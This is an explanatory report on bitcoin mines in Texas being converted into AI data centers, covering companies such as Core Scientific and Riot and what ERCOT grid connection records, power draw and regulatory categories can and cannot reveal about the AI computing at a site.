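# Bitcoin mines converted to AI data centers, and what their power records can show

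## What do a site's power records measure?

Bitcoin miners use computers to earn bitcoin, a digital currency. The computers calculate hashes, short fingerprints of data, until one meets a target that the bitcoin network sets, and the winner collects new coins and fees. Electricity is the main running cost, so mining companies looked for large grid connections in places with cheap power. AI companies now want those connections. A large AI data center can often be built in 12 to 24 months, while the power plants and lines to feed it typically take three to seven years, according to Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*. A site that already has its connection can skip much of that wait, and many mining companies, including the American company Core Scientific, are replacing mining machines with AI servers.

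A hypothetical site in Texas has permission to draw 100 megawatts (MW) from the grid. In its first year it mines bitcoin. Two years later, AI servers have replaced the mining machines, but the site uses the same land and substation, and the same grid agreement still allows it to draw 100 MW.

### Four uses and the machines they need

The chips in bitcoin mining machines compute hashes and can't do AI work, so converting a mine means replacing all its computers. The substation and transformers can stay. Xie and colleagues remark that crypto and AI share electrical infrastructure and computing hardware, but bitcoin mines and AI data centers share only the electrical infrastructure. Mining is also easy to interrupt, since a mine that stops for an hour loses little more than that hour's income. In *Grid Integration of Large Loads*, a report for a nonprofit group of grid engineers, Matevosyan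 and Mai (2026) describe mines as highly sensitive to energy prices and flexible in their consumption.

Conventional cloud means general-purpose computing, storage and web services, run mostly on ordinary processors. A cloud rack (a cabinet of servers) generally draws 7 to 10 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026). The load comes from millions of user requests that arrive independently (*From Barrier to Bridge*, 2026). Grid planners can usually predict this load from past data with standard methods (*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026).

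AI training and inference both need accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, defines an accelerator as a circuit board that carries an AI chip, memory and other components; several accelerators make up a server, and many connected servers make up a cluster. Huang and colleagues give a power range of 30 to 100 kilowatts for AI racks, and a recent NVIDIA rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts.

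Training creates or adjusts a model. Thousands of accelerators work on one calculation for days or months, computing and exchanging results in step. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 405B, which was trained on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Its load rises and falls with users' daily activity, and the operator can seldom delay a request because someone is waiting for the answer. Each request takes less power than a training run, but inference can account for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its life once requests run into the billions, Huang and colleagues report.

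These four uses can share a site. Matevosyan and Mai describe data centers in which one part serves the cloud, another trains AI models and another stores data. They also describe multi-tenant sites, where customers rent space and may install their own machines. The owner of a multi-tenant site is responsible for the grid connection but does not control what the tenants compute. If a Bitcoin miner becomes a landlord in this way, the power records are in its name, but someone else knows what the machines are running.

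### Capacity, draw and energy

People often quote "a 100 MW site" without saying which quantity they mean. The table gives invented figures for the imagined site, chosen to make a month of mining and a month of AI work match as closely as is plausible.

| Quantity | Meaning | Mining month | AI month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested capacity | Power the developer originally asked for | 150 MW | 150 MW |
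| Approved capacity | Most power the site may draw from the grid | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Peak draw | Highest draw during the month | 95 MW | 95 MW |
| Energy | Total consumption over 30 days | 61,920 MWh | 61,920 MWh |
| Average draw | Energy divided by 720 hours | 86 MW | 86 MW |
| Load factor | Average draw divided by peak draw | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Critical IT load at peak | Power that reaches the computers | about 90 MW | about 79–86 MW |

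Developers often request more power than they are approved to use. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, now calculates how much of each new request the grid can reliably serve in each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer who requests more than 100 MW normally receives either at least 100 MW for a given year or nothing. For requests of 100 MW or less, the developer normally receives either at least 90% of the request or nothing. The approved amount is a maximum, and a site may draw far less while equipment is being installed, or for as long as its owner chooses.

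Energy is power multiplied by time, and the load factor shows how steadily a site uses the power it draws at its peak:

load factor = energy ÷ (peak draw × hours) = 61,920 ÷ (95 × 720) ≈ 0.91

The mine reaches this figure by running at 95 MW for 648 hours and at 5 MW for the other 72. This drop is curtailment, a deliberate cut in power use, usually made when prices or grid stress are high. The AI servers reach the same figure by running continuously, with their power use fluctuating a little below 95 MW all month. The monthly totals are identical, but an hourly record would show the difference in this case.

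A sudden fall in a site's power draw may reflect a decision to curtail because of prices or an automatic failure of ride-through. Ride-through is a site's ability to stay connected and keep drawing power during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Matevosyan and Mai write that mines and AI data centers both tend to switch to backup supply when the voltage dips, and from the grid this looks as if the site had gone offline. Mughees and colleagues list 26 ride-through failures at crypto facilities in ERCOT between January 2023 and September 2025, each with a loss of more than 100 MW. They also list a line fault in July 2026 that disconnected more than 3,000 MW of data centers in and around Northern Virginia.

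Critical IT load is the measure closest to computing, but it can't be read from the grid connection. Engineers estimate it with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, which Mughees and colleagues assume for their example, cooling and losses take about 9% to 17% of the total, which gives the 79 to 86 MW in the table. This range is approximate because PUE is a ratio of energy over a period, and the ratio may differ at the moment of peak draw. The mining figure assumes that fans and losses take 5%.

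Real sites vary more than this. Servers use roughly 45% to 75% of a data center's power, and storage and networking use about 5% each, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Matevosyan and Mai reproduce. With those shares, a site that peaks at 95 MW could have between 52 and 81 MW of computing equipment, including storage and networking.

### The records and who holds them

No single file contains all these quantities, because they arise at different times and different organizations keep them. The Texas sequence is useful to follow because ERCOT publishes its rules and the imagined site is above the 75 MW threshold for a Large Load under those rules. The sequence comes mainly from ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026), a chapter of its planning guide.

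- Connection request: the developer gives its project data to the local transmission company, which owns the high-voltage lines and submits the data to ERCOT. The file includes the requested capacity and a Load Commissioning Plan, a schedule of the steps by which the site will raise its peak draw. The developer, the transmission company and ERCOT hold it. Customer-specific information is confidential under ERCOT's rules.
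- Study: until July 2026 the transmission company led a separate study for each site and sent the final report only to ERCOT and to other affected transmission companies. The developer could ask for a redacted copy. ERCOT now conducts one system-wide study of the eligible requests, under the name Batch Zero, and must deliver the report to the transmission and distribution companies by April 9, 2027.
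- Agreement: the developer and the transmission company sign it and keep it. Under the new process ERCOT receives a notarized statement that the developer has signed. The transmission company then updates the Load Commissioning Plan to match the capacity in the agreement.
- Approval to energize: ERCOT gives this in writing before a new site may take power, after checks that include working telemetry (live measurements sent to the grid operator). The request form is on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page; the completed form and the approval stay with ERCOT and the companies involved.
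- Meter readings: the utility that serves the site holds the readings at the grid connection, and ERCOT receives telemetry where its rules require it. The site's operator holds any readings from meters inside the fence, which are the ones that can separate computers from cooling.
- Load forecast: utilities and regional grid operators compile forecasts from expected projects and other data, and report them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, on its Form 714. By then the single site has usually disappeared into a regional total.

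The early records are the least reliable guide to what exists, because developers often file requests for one project with several utilities and build only where the terms suit them. Xie and colleagues warn that planners who add up these requests will overstate demand. Power plant developers have long done the same, and historically fewer than a quarter of the projects they queued reached operation.

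Matevosyan and Mai cite an estimate that US utility and regional forecasts include about 90 gigawatts of data center demand through 2030, while outside benchmarks suggest perhaps 65. Texas now requires a developer requesting electric service to disclose any similar request it has made in the state if approval of that other request would lead it to change, delay or withdraw the project. This should reduce double counting, at least within Texas. But a request is evidence only of what a developer intends, so anyone trying to count running computers needs meter readings.

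### Power as a sign of AI capacity

Records made for grid planning and billing have also attracted interest as a way to find AI hardware. Several groups have proposed international agreements to restrict or monitor the development of the most powerful AI models, and such agreements would require locating that hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that five included power monitoring.

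A cluster with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW around the clock, which few buildings do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so a search that starts with large loads has a fairly short list to check. Large loads are also hard to hide, because they leave traces in utility records and nearly all their electricity becomes heat, which takes cooling equipment large enough to see from above. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

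An owner can avoid detection by generating power off the grid, and a utility may refuse to hand over its records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat power as one signal to combine with satellite images and other sources, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW detection limit depends on a single analysis. The argument is still good for large sites on the public grid, because a company supplying a 100 MW load is very unlikely to miss it.

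The argument supports finding a site, but the utility already knows where a converted mine is and has billed it for years. It is hard to tell whether the site is mining Bitcoin or running AI, and a large, steady load is poor evidence of which. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the size of a load does not identify a facility as AI, and they list crypto mines among the facilities that can look similar, along with smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals. They cite a US government count of 137 crypto mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average of 75 MW per site is well inside the range where the search for AI clusters would begin.

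Power density per square mile also does not show whether a site mines bitcoin or runs AI. Xie and colleagues put crypto mining campuses at 1,000 to 2,000 MW per square mile, between large AI campuses at 500 to 1,000 and the densest AI sites at 2,000 to 3,000. Official statistics are little help because most do not measure AI data centers separately, according to Huang and colleagues. The IEA estimates that servers with accelerators used about 15% of data center electricity in 2024, but this figure is global and cannot be applied to a single site.

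The imagined site had no AI capacity in its first year. Two years later, at a rough ratio of 10 MW per 10,000 chips, it could have the equivalent of about 95,000 H100s. Its approved capacity, peak draw and monthly energy could be the same in both years, because a megawatt measures how fast the site uses electricity, not what its machines do with it.

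## How does a bitcoin mine become an AI data center?

Core Scientific has built and run bitcoin mines since 2017 and now intends to convert all the power capacity it controls to AI. Because the company is listed on Nasdaq, it has to publish its accounts, so outsiders can follow the change fairly closely. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to the US securities regulator, lists ten sites in seven states at the end of 2025, with a combined utility capacity of 1,426 MW.

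### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

In February 2024 Core Scientific signed a long-term contract to provide CoreWeave, a company that buys AI chips and rents out access to them, with 16 MW at a site in Austin, Texas. A second contract, for 200 MW, followed in June. CoreWeave then used several options to expand, bringing the total to about 590 MW by early 2025. Contracts of this kind run for ten years or more. The 2024 deal was worth $3.5 billion, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. In July 2026 Core Scientific (2026) reported leases worth more than $24 billion in all, including more than $14 billion from the chip designer AMD, so the expanded CoreWeave contracts are probably worth about $10 billion.

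In this arrangement, called colocation, the landlord provides the building, power, cooling and security, and the customer installs and runs its own computers. Core Scientific's largest site, in Denton, Texas, involves at least five organizations. Core Scientific leases the site from its owner and operates the buildings. It buys electricity from the city's utility, Denton Municipal Electric, and passes the cost on to CoreWeave, which owns the chips. The end user is probably OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and company documents. Core Scientific is the utility's customer, but only CoreWeave or OpenAI could say whether the Denton chips were training a model or answering requests.

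On July 7, 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific with its own shares, which would have put the chips, the buildings and the power contracts under one owner. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down on October 30, and the company ended the agreement the same day. It paid no termination fee, though it had spent $21.6 million on advisers. CoreWeave continued to lease from Core Scientific and remained its only source of colocation revenue until at least early 2026.

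Delivery has been quick since then. Core Scientific was billing for 225 MW in the first quarter of 2026, 395 MW in the second and 437 MW by mid-July. By its third-quarter results it was billing for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). If all 485 MW is CoreWeave's, about four fifths of the 590 MW is in service. In March Core Scientific expected to deliver the rest by early 2027.

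The accounts also show the change of use in a way that a grid connection file can't, because they split the company's electricity costs between mining and colocation. Colocation made up about 9% of Core Scientific's power spending in the second quarter of 2025 and about 63% a year later. These figures are in dollars, not megawatt-hours, and cover the whole company, so they don't establish what any one site uses its power for.

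Pecos, in West Texas, is the next large conversion. Core Scientific (2026) announced in April that it had begun to turn the campus, where 300 MW was still mining bitcoin, into an AI data center. It wants to expand the site to about 1,500 MW of grid capacity, enough for about 1,000 MW of tenants' computers. So far, ERCOT has given conditional status only to the existing 300 MW and another 300 MW of studied load, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*.

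### The steps of a conversion

Companies differ in the details, but a large conversion tends to go through the following steps.

1. **Tenant.** The miner looks for a customer, because customers influence the design and often help to pay for it. Core Scientific believes that it could develop up to 500 MW a year, but only with customer commitments and financing.
2. **Power.** The miner keeps its grid agreement and settles with the utility how fast the new load will grow. A change of use may also trigger new grid rules. Many utilities now ask for collateral and minimum monthly payments before they reserve a large amount of capacity.
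3. **Clearance.** Workers switch off the mining machines and remove them. They then strip the old halls or demolish them.
4. **Construction.** Contractors install new electrical equipment, cooling, backup generators and fiber connections, in old buildings or new ones.
5. **Energizing.** Power reaches the finished hall.
6. **Installation.** The tenant brings in its servers and starts to pay rent.

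The miner mainly keeps the land and the grid connection. The substation stays too, although it may belong to the utility. At Rockdale, Texas, the mining company Riot Platforms also had a dedicated water supply and fiber, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

Much of the rest has to be replaced. AI racks draw so much power that halls designed for air cooling often can't remove the heat, so new halls increasingly use liquid cooling or a mix of liquid and air. A mine can stop when the power fails, but an AI tenant pays for continuous service, and Core Scientific's AI halls have backup generators.

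Core Scientific's accounts are good evidence of how much of a mine a conversion can destroy. The company kept buildings and equipment on its books at their old value after deciding to demolish them. It found the error while preparing its 2025 accounts, after a change of auditor, and judged it serious enough to restate its results back to 2024. It now reports $122.9 million of write-downs on property and equipment for 2024 alone. At sites like these, converting a mine means building a new data center that uses the old mine's grid connection.

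#### Time

A conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months or longer from choosing the site to switching on the power, not counting the wait for a grid connection. The conversion at Denton took about as long. Construction began in November 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the site now has 262 MW of computing power, with its latest satellite image dating from July 2026. So a large conversion avoids the years of waiting for a grid connection, but apparently doesn't shorten construction much. Conversions face the same shortages as other building projects, and transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or more to arrive.

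Small retrofits can be much faster. In January 2026, Riot announced a lease to AMD at Rockdale, and it delivered the first 25 MW in the second quarter. Hyperscale Data, a smaller company with a mine in Michigan, planned to bring 10 MW into operation within 90 days of signing a customer and another 10 MW in the next 90 days, according to Particle News' *Hyperscale Data signals move from bitcoin mining to 20 MW* (2026).

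#### Cost

Riot expected to spend $89.8 million on the first 25 MW at Rockdale, or about $3.6 million per megawatt. The figure is low because Riot reused existing buildings, and it excludes AMD's computers. Riot arranged $573 million of interim finance for its next Rockdale lease, which is for 191 MW. That is $3 million per megawatt and covers only the initial development costs.

The computers cost far more than the conversion. Epoch AI estimates that Denton has cost $9.9 billion so far, or about $38 million per megawatt of computing power. An estimate that high must include the chips. If Denton's buildings had cost as little as Riot's retrofit, they would account for less than a tenth of the total.

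Tenants may pay for the buildings as well. In the last quarter of 2025, CoreWeave funded $226.2 million of Core Scientific's $279.2 million in capital spending, and the contracts cap Core Scientific's contribution at a fixed amount. This has let a mining company with modest profits build on a very large scale. Core Scientific also issued about $4.3 billion of debt in the first half of 2026.

### From grid capacity to computers

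Mining companies tend to quote gross capacity, the amount of power in their agreements with utilities. AI leases usually refer to critical IT load, which is smaller. Core Scientific calls its version of this measure "leasable" capacity and defines it as the non-redundant IT load its sites could support, whether or not a customer has signed for it. The table compares the two quantities.

| Site | Gross capacity | Critical IT load | Ratio |
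|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, all ten sites, end of 2025 | 1,426 MW | about 920 MW | 0.65 |
| Pecos, as planned | about 1,500 MW | about 1,000 MW | 0.67 |
| Denton | 394 MW | 260 MW contracted, 282 MW projected | 0.66–0.72 |
| Austin | 20 MW | 16 MW contracted | 0.80 |
| Corsicana (Riot) | about 1,000 MW | 910 MW | 0.91 |

Cooling and electrical losses explain only part of the gap at Core Scientific. At a PUE of 1.2, 920 MW of computers would need 1,104 MW from the grid, and the company has 322 MW more than that. Some of the extra is probably a margin for hot days, when cooling uses the most power. Some may be capacity the company holds for later use, which its definition of gross capacity includes.

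The Corsicana ratio is less certain. In January 2026, Riot had about 1,700 MW of approved capacity at its two Texas sites. Rockdale had 700 MW of that, which leaves about 1,000 MW for Corsicana. A ratio of 0.91 would require a very efficient site with almost no reserve. Riot may also have obtained more grid capacity since January.

Even the gross figure varies between records. Core Scientific gives 394 MW for Denton in its annual report, while The Energy Mag lists two Denton loads totaling 371 MW, both exempt from ERCOT's Batch Zero study. At the ratios in the table, a 100 MW connection could serve 65 to 91 MW of AI servers, which is a wide range for estimating the number of chips.

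### Other sites, other patterns

Riot's campus at Corsicana, Texas, is the largest single conversion among these cases. *Riot Platforms bets on AI-era data centers as Bitcoin windfall boosts earnings* (Kansal, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the company had just started to develop 112 MW of new capacity there. A year later Riot leased out the whole campus, which leaves no long-term room for mining. The lease covers 910 MW of critical IT load for 15 years and is worth about $28 billion, according to *Riot Platforms*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory. Baxtel cites a Bitcoin Magazine report that Riot's quarterly filing names the tenant as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

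Rockdale, about 100 miles away, is a better example of a site with two uses. Riot has a 700 MW grid connection there and intends to convert all of it over time. By the summer of 2026 it had delivered 25 MW to AMD. Riot still describes itself as operating bitcoin mines in central Texas, so Rockdale is very likely mining and hosting AI at once. By the ratios above, those 25 MW of servers would need roughly 27 to 38 MW from the grid, or about 5% of the connection. A register that listed the whole 700 MW under one use would either omit the AI data center or greatly overstate its size.

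The share will grow, as Riot has also leased 191 MW of critical IT load at Rockdale. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, from Riot's law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the tenant only as "a leading frontier AI lab". Even when a tenant is named, the end user may be unclear. AMD designs AI chips and might use the servers itself or let others use them.

Hyperscale Data closed its Michigan mine completely because it needed the power and rack space for a tenant. An unnamed California company signed a lease in June 2026 for 20 MW, with a possible expansion to 52 MW. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* that mining stopped on September 1 and that the AI capacity was due in the fourth quarter. Hyperscale still mines in Montana, where it is looking into another 125 MW of power, according to The Block's *Hyperscale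 Data shares hit all-time low as company flips Michigan site* (2026).

Core Scientific is building next to the old mine at Pecos. The campus covers about 100 acres of leased land, with mining halls and a substation on one parcel and a field of mining containers on the other, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*. Work on the first AI hall began in early 2026, little more than a year after the company finished a large expansion of the mining halls. The plan for Denton also involved building around the existing facility. Epoch AI found that plan in the records of the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which registers building projects. Such records can reveal a conversion even when the grid capacity doesn't change.

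Mining companies also build some AI data centers from scratch, and searching a list of old mines would miss these sites. Hut 8, another miner, has leased out a new AI facility at the Beacon Point campus in Nueces County, Texas, with approval for up to 1,000 MW. The lease is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, and Hut 8 declined to name the tenant, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

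### Signed, energized and in use

Company announcements mix capacity that is running with capacity that may not exist for years. The next table separates the two, using the latest figures from the companies and from Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*.

| Landlord and tenant | Signed | In service | Schedule for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, all AI tenants | about 1,100 MW | 485 MW | CoreWeave's share by early 2027 |
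| Riot at Rockdale, AMD | 50 MW | 25 MW | 10 MW in November 2026, 15 MW in May 2027 |
| Riot at Rockdale, unnamed AI lab | 191 MW | none | 96 MW in December 2027, all by June 2028 |
| Riot at Corsicana, Anthropic | 910 MW | none reported | 112 MW under development since 2025 |
| Hyperscale Data in Michigan, unnamed tenant | 20 MW | none by early September | fourth quarter of 2026 |

These leases add up to about 2,270 MW, of which the landlords have reported about 510 MW in service. Adding up press releases would overstate the AI capacity operating at these sites more than fourfold. The gap should narrow over the next two years if the projects stay on schedule, but such projects sometimes run late. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast in November 2025 because a data center developer, which it did not name, was behind schedule. CoreWeave's customer had to accept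 a later delivery.

The term "in service" is also ambiguous. In early March 2026, Core Scientific had energized about 350 MW for CoreWeave but was billing for only about 200 MW. According to MarketBeat, a financial news site, the company's managers explained that energized capacity has received power and is generally within 90 days of billing. They said they would report billing megawatts from then on. Billing is a stricter measure, but it doesn't prove that the chips are busy, because large colocation leases often require customers to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Only a reading of actual power draw would show whether the servers are idle.

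### Why miners convert, and why some keep mining

Mining has become a poor business for Core Scientific. In April 2024 the bitcoin network halved the reward for each block of transactions from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin, as its rules require about every four years. Competition from other miners also reduces what each machine earns. In the second quarter of 2026, the company earned $21.5 million in revenue from mining for itself and spent $33.7 million on it, a gross margin of minus 56%, compared with 59% for colocation.

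The gap is wider when revenue is compared with spending on power. Core Scientific earned about $1.21 for each dollar it spent that quarter on power for its own mining machines. It received about $3.90 for each dollar of power that went to colocation, and the tenant bore the risk of higher power prices. Colocation revenue is also predictable because the tenant signs for a decade or more and pays a fixed fee for capacity, while a miner's income depends on the price of bitcoin.

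The $1.21 partly explains why some companies keep mining. Mining did not cover all its costs, but it brought in more than its electricity cost. A company that already owns the machines and has committed to buying the power may therefore lose less by running them than by switching them off. Riot treats mining as a source of cash for building its data centers, according to Baxtel.

A company that keeps some mining machines also keeps a load that it can turn off at little cost, at least until a tenant wants the space. This is useful because some of Core Scientific's power contracts are interruptible, which means the site receives bill credits for cutting its use when the supplier asks. An AI hall would have to switch to its generators or interrupt a customer who is paying for continuous service.

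Miners have also been suspected of running machines just to keep a grid connection until the AI halls are ready. Core Scientific's filings partly support this suspicion. The company says it will continue to mine during conversion only to meet existing power commitments at the sites it is converting, or to honor a small number of contracts with mining customers. It also aims to "retain access to electrical power under our control" as it converts its sites. Some utilities now set minimum levels of use, partly to discourage companies from reserving power they don't need, a practice known as power banking.

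This is good evidence that Core Scientific mines to fulfill its power contracts while it builds. It is weaker evidence that the company would lose its connections if it stopped mining, because a power commitment may only require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity. Riot appears to mine for the cash instead. Hyperscale Data, by contrast, stopped mining in Michigan before its tenant's servers were due to start.

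The two approaches should look different on a meter. In Michigan, consumption should have fallen sharply in September 2026 and then risen again as the AI servers came on. If a company continues mining until each new hall is ready, the old machines can keep consumption high throughout the work, and the utility may never see a drop between mining and AI.

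## What do grid connection files say about use, and when are they updated?

The utility and the grid operator hold a site's connection file as well as its meter readings. In Texas, the file includes a project type. ERCOT classifies large electricity users that request a connection as data centers, cryptocurrency mines or one of several kinds of industry.

### The labels in ERCOT's queue

In December 2025 ERCOT was tracking about 226 GW of large load requests. Wang reported in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (2025) that data centers made up 72.9%, crypto mines 8.8% and projects that combine the two 1.2%. That is roughly 165 GW of data centers, 20 GW of mines and just under 3 GW of combined sites. The rest came from hydrogen producers and industrial plants.

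The queue has more than doubled since then, and the newer totals are given with only the data center share. ERCOT (2026) counted about 410 GW in late March, 87% of it data centers. By late May the total was 438 GW and the share 89%, according to ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026). In early August the total was about 474 GW and the share 90%, according to a letter by the state's governor cited in the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

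If ERCOT still counts mines separately, they share the remaining 10%, or about 47 GW, with hydrogen and industry. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the utility AEP Texas counts its crypto customers as data centers, and that data centers, counted this way, make up 88% of the 41 GW it has contracted to add through 2030. The same mine could therefore be listed as a data center in AEP's total and as a crypto project in ERCOT's.

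ERCOT's count has no category for AI, so a training campus and a web-hosting center are both listed as data centers. ERCOT's staff evidently know what many applicants plan to build, since their March slides describe a rush of requests from AI data centers. The combined category would suit a mixed site like Rockdale. But the categories describe what developers planned when they requested a connection, and a mine that converts later may never have to submit another request.

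Outsiders can't look up a particular site either. Under rule NPRR1267, ERCOT may publish the queue only as total megawatts, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* by the independent tracker LLI Radar. In its breakdown by transmission company, ERCOT also merges groups of fewer than five customers to protect their data.

ERCOT collects a second label that would be more useful to an investigator. In 2025 it told transmission companies to enter an end-use industry for each of the larger load points in its grid model by September 1 (ERCOT's *M-A052125-03* (2025)). ERCOT's *M-A052125-04 Reminder* (2025) gave the same deadline to power plant owners with large loads on their private networks. Each label applies to an individual point on the grid, so it could identify a single mine. But ERCOT handles the labels in restricted systems, and an industry label doesn't distinguish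 training from inference. The AI halls at Rockdale are also newer than September 2025, so a label entered for that site then is correct today only if someone has since revised it.

### Requested, approved and observed megawatts

A large project passes through up to five stages in ERCOT's count, which ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines as follows.

- No Studies Submitted: ERCOT knows about the project but lacks the information to begin a review. Megawatts that ERCOT has reviewed and not approved also return to this stage.
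- Under ERCOT Review: ERCOT is reviewing the project's studies.
- Planning Studies Approved: ERCOT has approved the required studies.
- Approved to Energize but Not Operational: the site may take power, but ERCOT hasn't seen it operate.
- Observed Energized: the site is fully operational, and ERCOT counts it at the highest draw it has ever reached.

Most of the queue is in the early stages. The table compares the requests with what ERCOT had approved and what it could see on the grid.

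| Measure, March 2026 | Megawatts | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 410,000 | 100% |
| Approved to energize | 9,042 | 2.2% |
| Observed: sum of each site's own monthly peak | 3,883 | 0.9% |
| Observed: highest combined draw in the month | 3,801 | 0.9% |

ERCOT's slides date the two observed figures to March 2025. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the slides are from March 2026 and LLI Radar lists the figure under March 2026.

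Approved sites were drawing about 43% of the power they were allowed. Some of the gap is capacity that owners haven't built yet. The two observed figures differ by only 2%, so nearly all the sites were close to their own peaks at the same time. Mines and AI data centers could both produce this pattern, because both tend to run steadily when power is cheap.

The last stage counts a site's all-time peak, which can't fall. If a mine once drew 195 MW and its owner then emptied the halls for a year of conversion work, ERCOT's count for the site would still be 195 MW. The site's monthly figures would fall, but ERCOT publishes those only as sums over many sites.

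### One legal class for mines and data centers

Since August 1, 2026, ERCOT's rules have included a legal definition that covers both Bitcoin mines and AI data centers. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which oversees ERCOT, approved it on July 9 as Nodal Protocol Revision Request 1308 (NPRR1308). ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on that request defines a Large Load as one or more facilities at a single site, behind one or more common connection points, with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW. A Large Computational Load (LCL) is a Large Load in which at least 50% of the demand consists of "power electronic based load, specifically computational load", and the definition's two examples are data centers and cryptocurrency mining facilities.

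Power electronics are the circuits that convert the grid's alternating current into the direct current that chips need. They react to a voltage dip within a fraction of a second, much faster than a conventional motor would stop. ERCOT wanted the class so that it could set ride-through rules for such sites. It warned that without those rules, sudden losses of computing load would grow large enough to threaten the grid's stability. It makes sense to treat mines and data centers alike when setting these rules.

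A conversion also doesn't change a site's legal class. Computers use more than half of the power in both mines and data centers, so both pass the 50% test, as does a site that is half mine and half AI. ERCOT told a committee in December 2025 that it had based the 50% threshold on observed demand patterns, according to Grid Monitor's *12/10/2025 PRS Meeting Summary* (2025).

ERCOT's drafts used the term "Large Electronic Load" until spring 2026, so anyone searching older files needs that term. ERCOT (2026) changed it to "Large Computational Load" only because the abbreviation LEL already stood for Low Emergency Limit, so the change doesn't mean that ERCOT had started to ask about computing.

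### Changes that lead to a new study

The most thorough review of a site takes place when ERCOT studies its connection. Section 9.2.1 of ERCOT's Planning Guide lists the changes that require such a study, and ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2026), from its reliability and operations committee, reproduces the current text. There are three:

- a new Large Load;
- a modification that raises a facility's peak demand by 75 MW or more;
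- a modification that moves or adds a connection point to a different electrical bus on a different circuit. A bus is the set of conductors in a substation where lines and transformers meet.

A conversion that keeps a mine's peak demand the same meets none of these conditions, because the Large Load already exists and uses the same substation. The site's owner can therefore replace every computer there without a new ERCOT study.

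Some conversions will still require a study. An owner might add a second supply from another circuit to reduce the risk of outages, and that would need a study even if the site's total demand didn't change. Growth in demand is probably the more common reason, as at Pecos, where the additional load must be studied.

Since June 2026 that process has been Batch Zero, which the PUCT approved as Planning Guide Revision Request 145 (PGRR145). ERCOT sorts each large project into one of three groups. ERCOT (2026) explains that many "base load" projects effectively keep the capacity that earlier studies allocated to them. "Studied load" goes into the new system-wide study, and "excluded load" waits for a later one. The Energy Mag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) advises investors who follow miners' AI projects to separate operating capacity, capacity preserved as base load and capacity that a company has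 only requested. It lists the 2 GW Sweetwater hub of IREN, another mining company, among the sites with conditional base load status. Base load status protects an amount of capacity, and a miner can keep it while changing its plans for the computers.

### The duty to update a dynamic model

Large Loads must also supply a dynamic model, a mathematical description of the site that engineers use to simulate its response to a disturbance. If the owner of a site that is already running modifies it so that the model becomes invalid, section 9.6 of the Planning Guide requires the owner to notify the local utility and provide a new one, even if the site's load hasn't grown. The utility then passes the new model to ERCOT.

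A full conversion would very likely make the old model invalid, because it replaces the power supplies, the cooling and often the backup system. ERCOT has been working with Texas A&M University on more accurate models. By April 2026 the university had released one for crypto mines and was still developing another for data centers, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). The separate models suggest that the engineers don't expect one model to fit both uses, even though both may belong to the same legal class.

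This makes the model update the best existing record of a conversion at constant size, but it has weaknesses. The owner initially decides whether the old model is still valid. The duty applies to "a previously provided dynamic load model", so an old mine that never supplied one may have nothing to update. Switching the same servers from training to inference replaces no equipment, so an owner could reasonably conclude that the model is still valid.

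The models are also poor. In its April update, ERCOT described the dynamic models for Large Loads as inaccurate and inadequate for studying the effect on the grid. ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT that by August it had reviewed 290 models for Batch Zero and found about 18% acceptable on first review. More than four in five failed even though the developers' places in the queue depended on the review, so models of older sites that nobody has reviewed recently are unlikely to be better.

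### PGRR144 and changes at constant size

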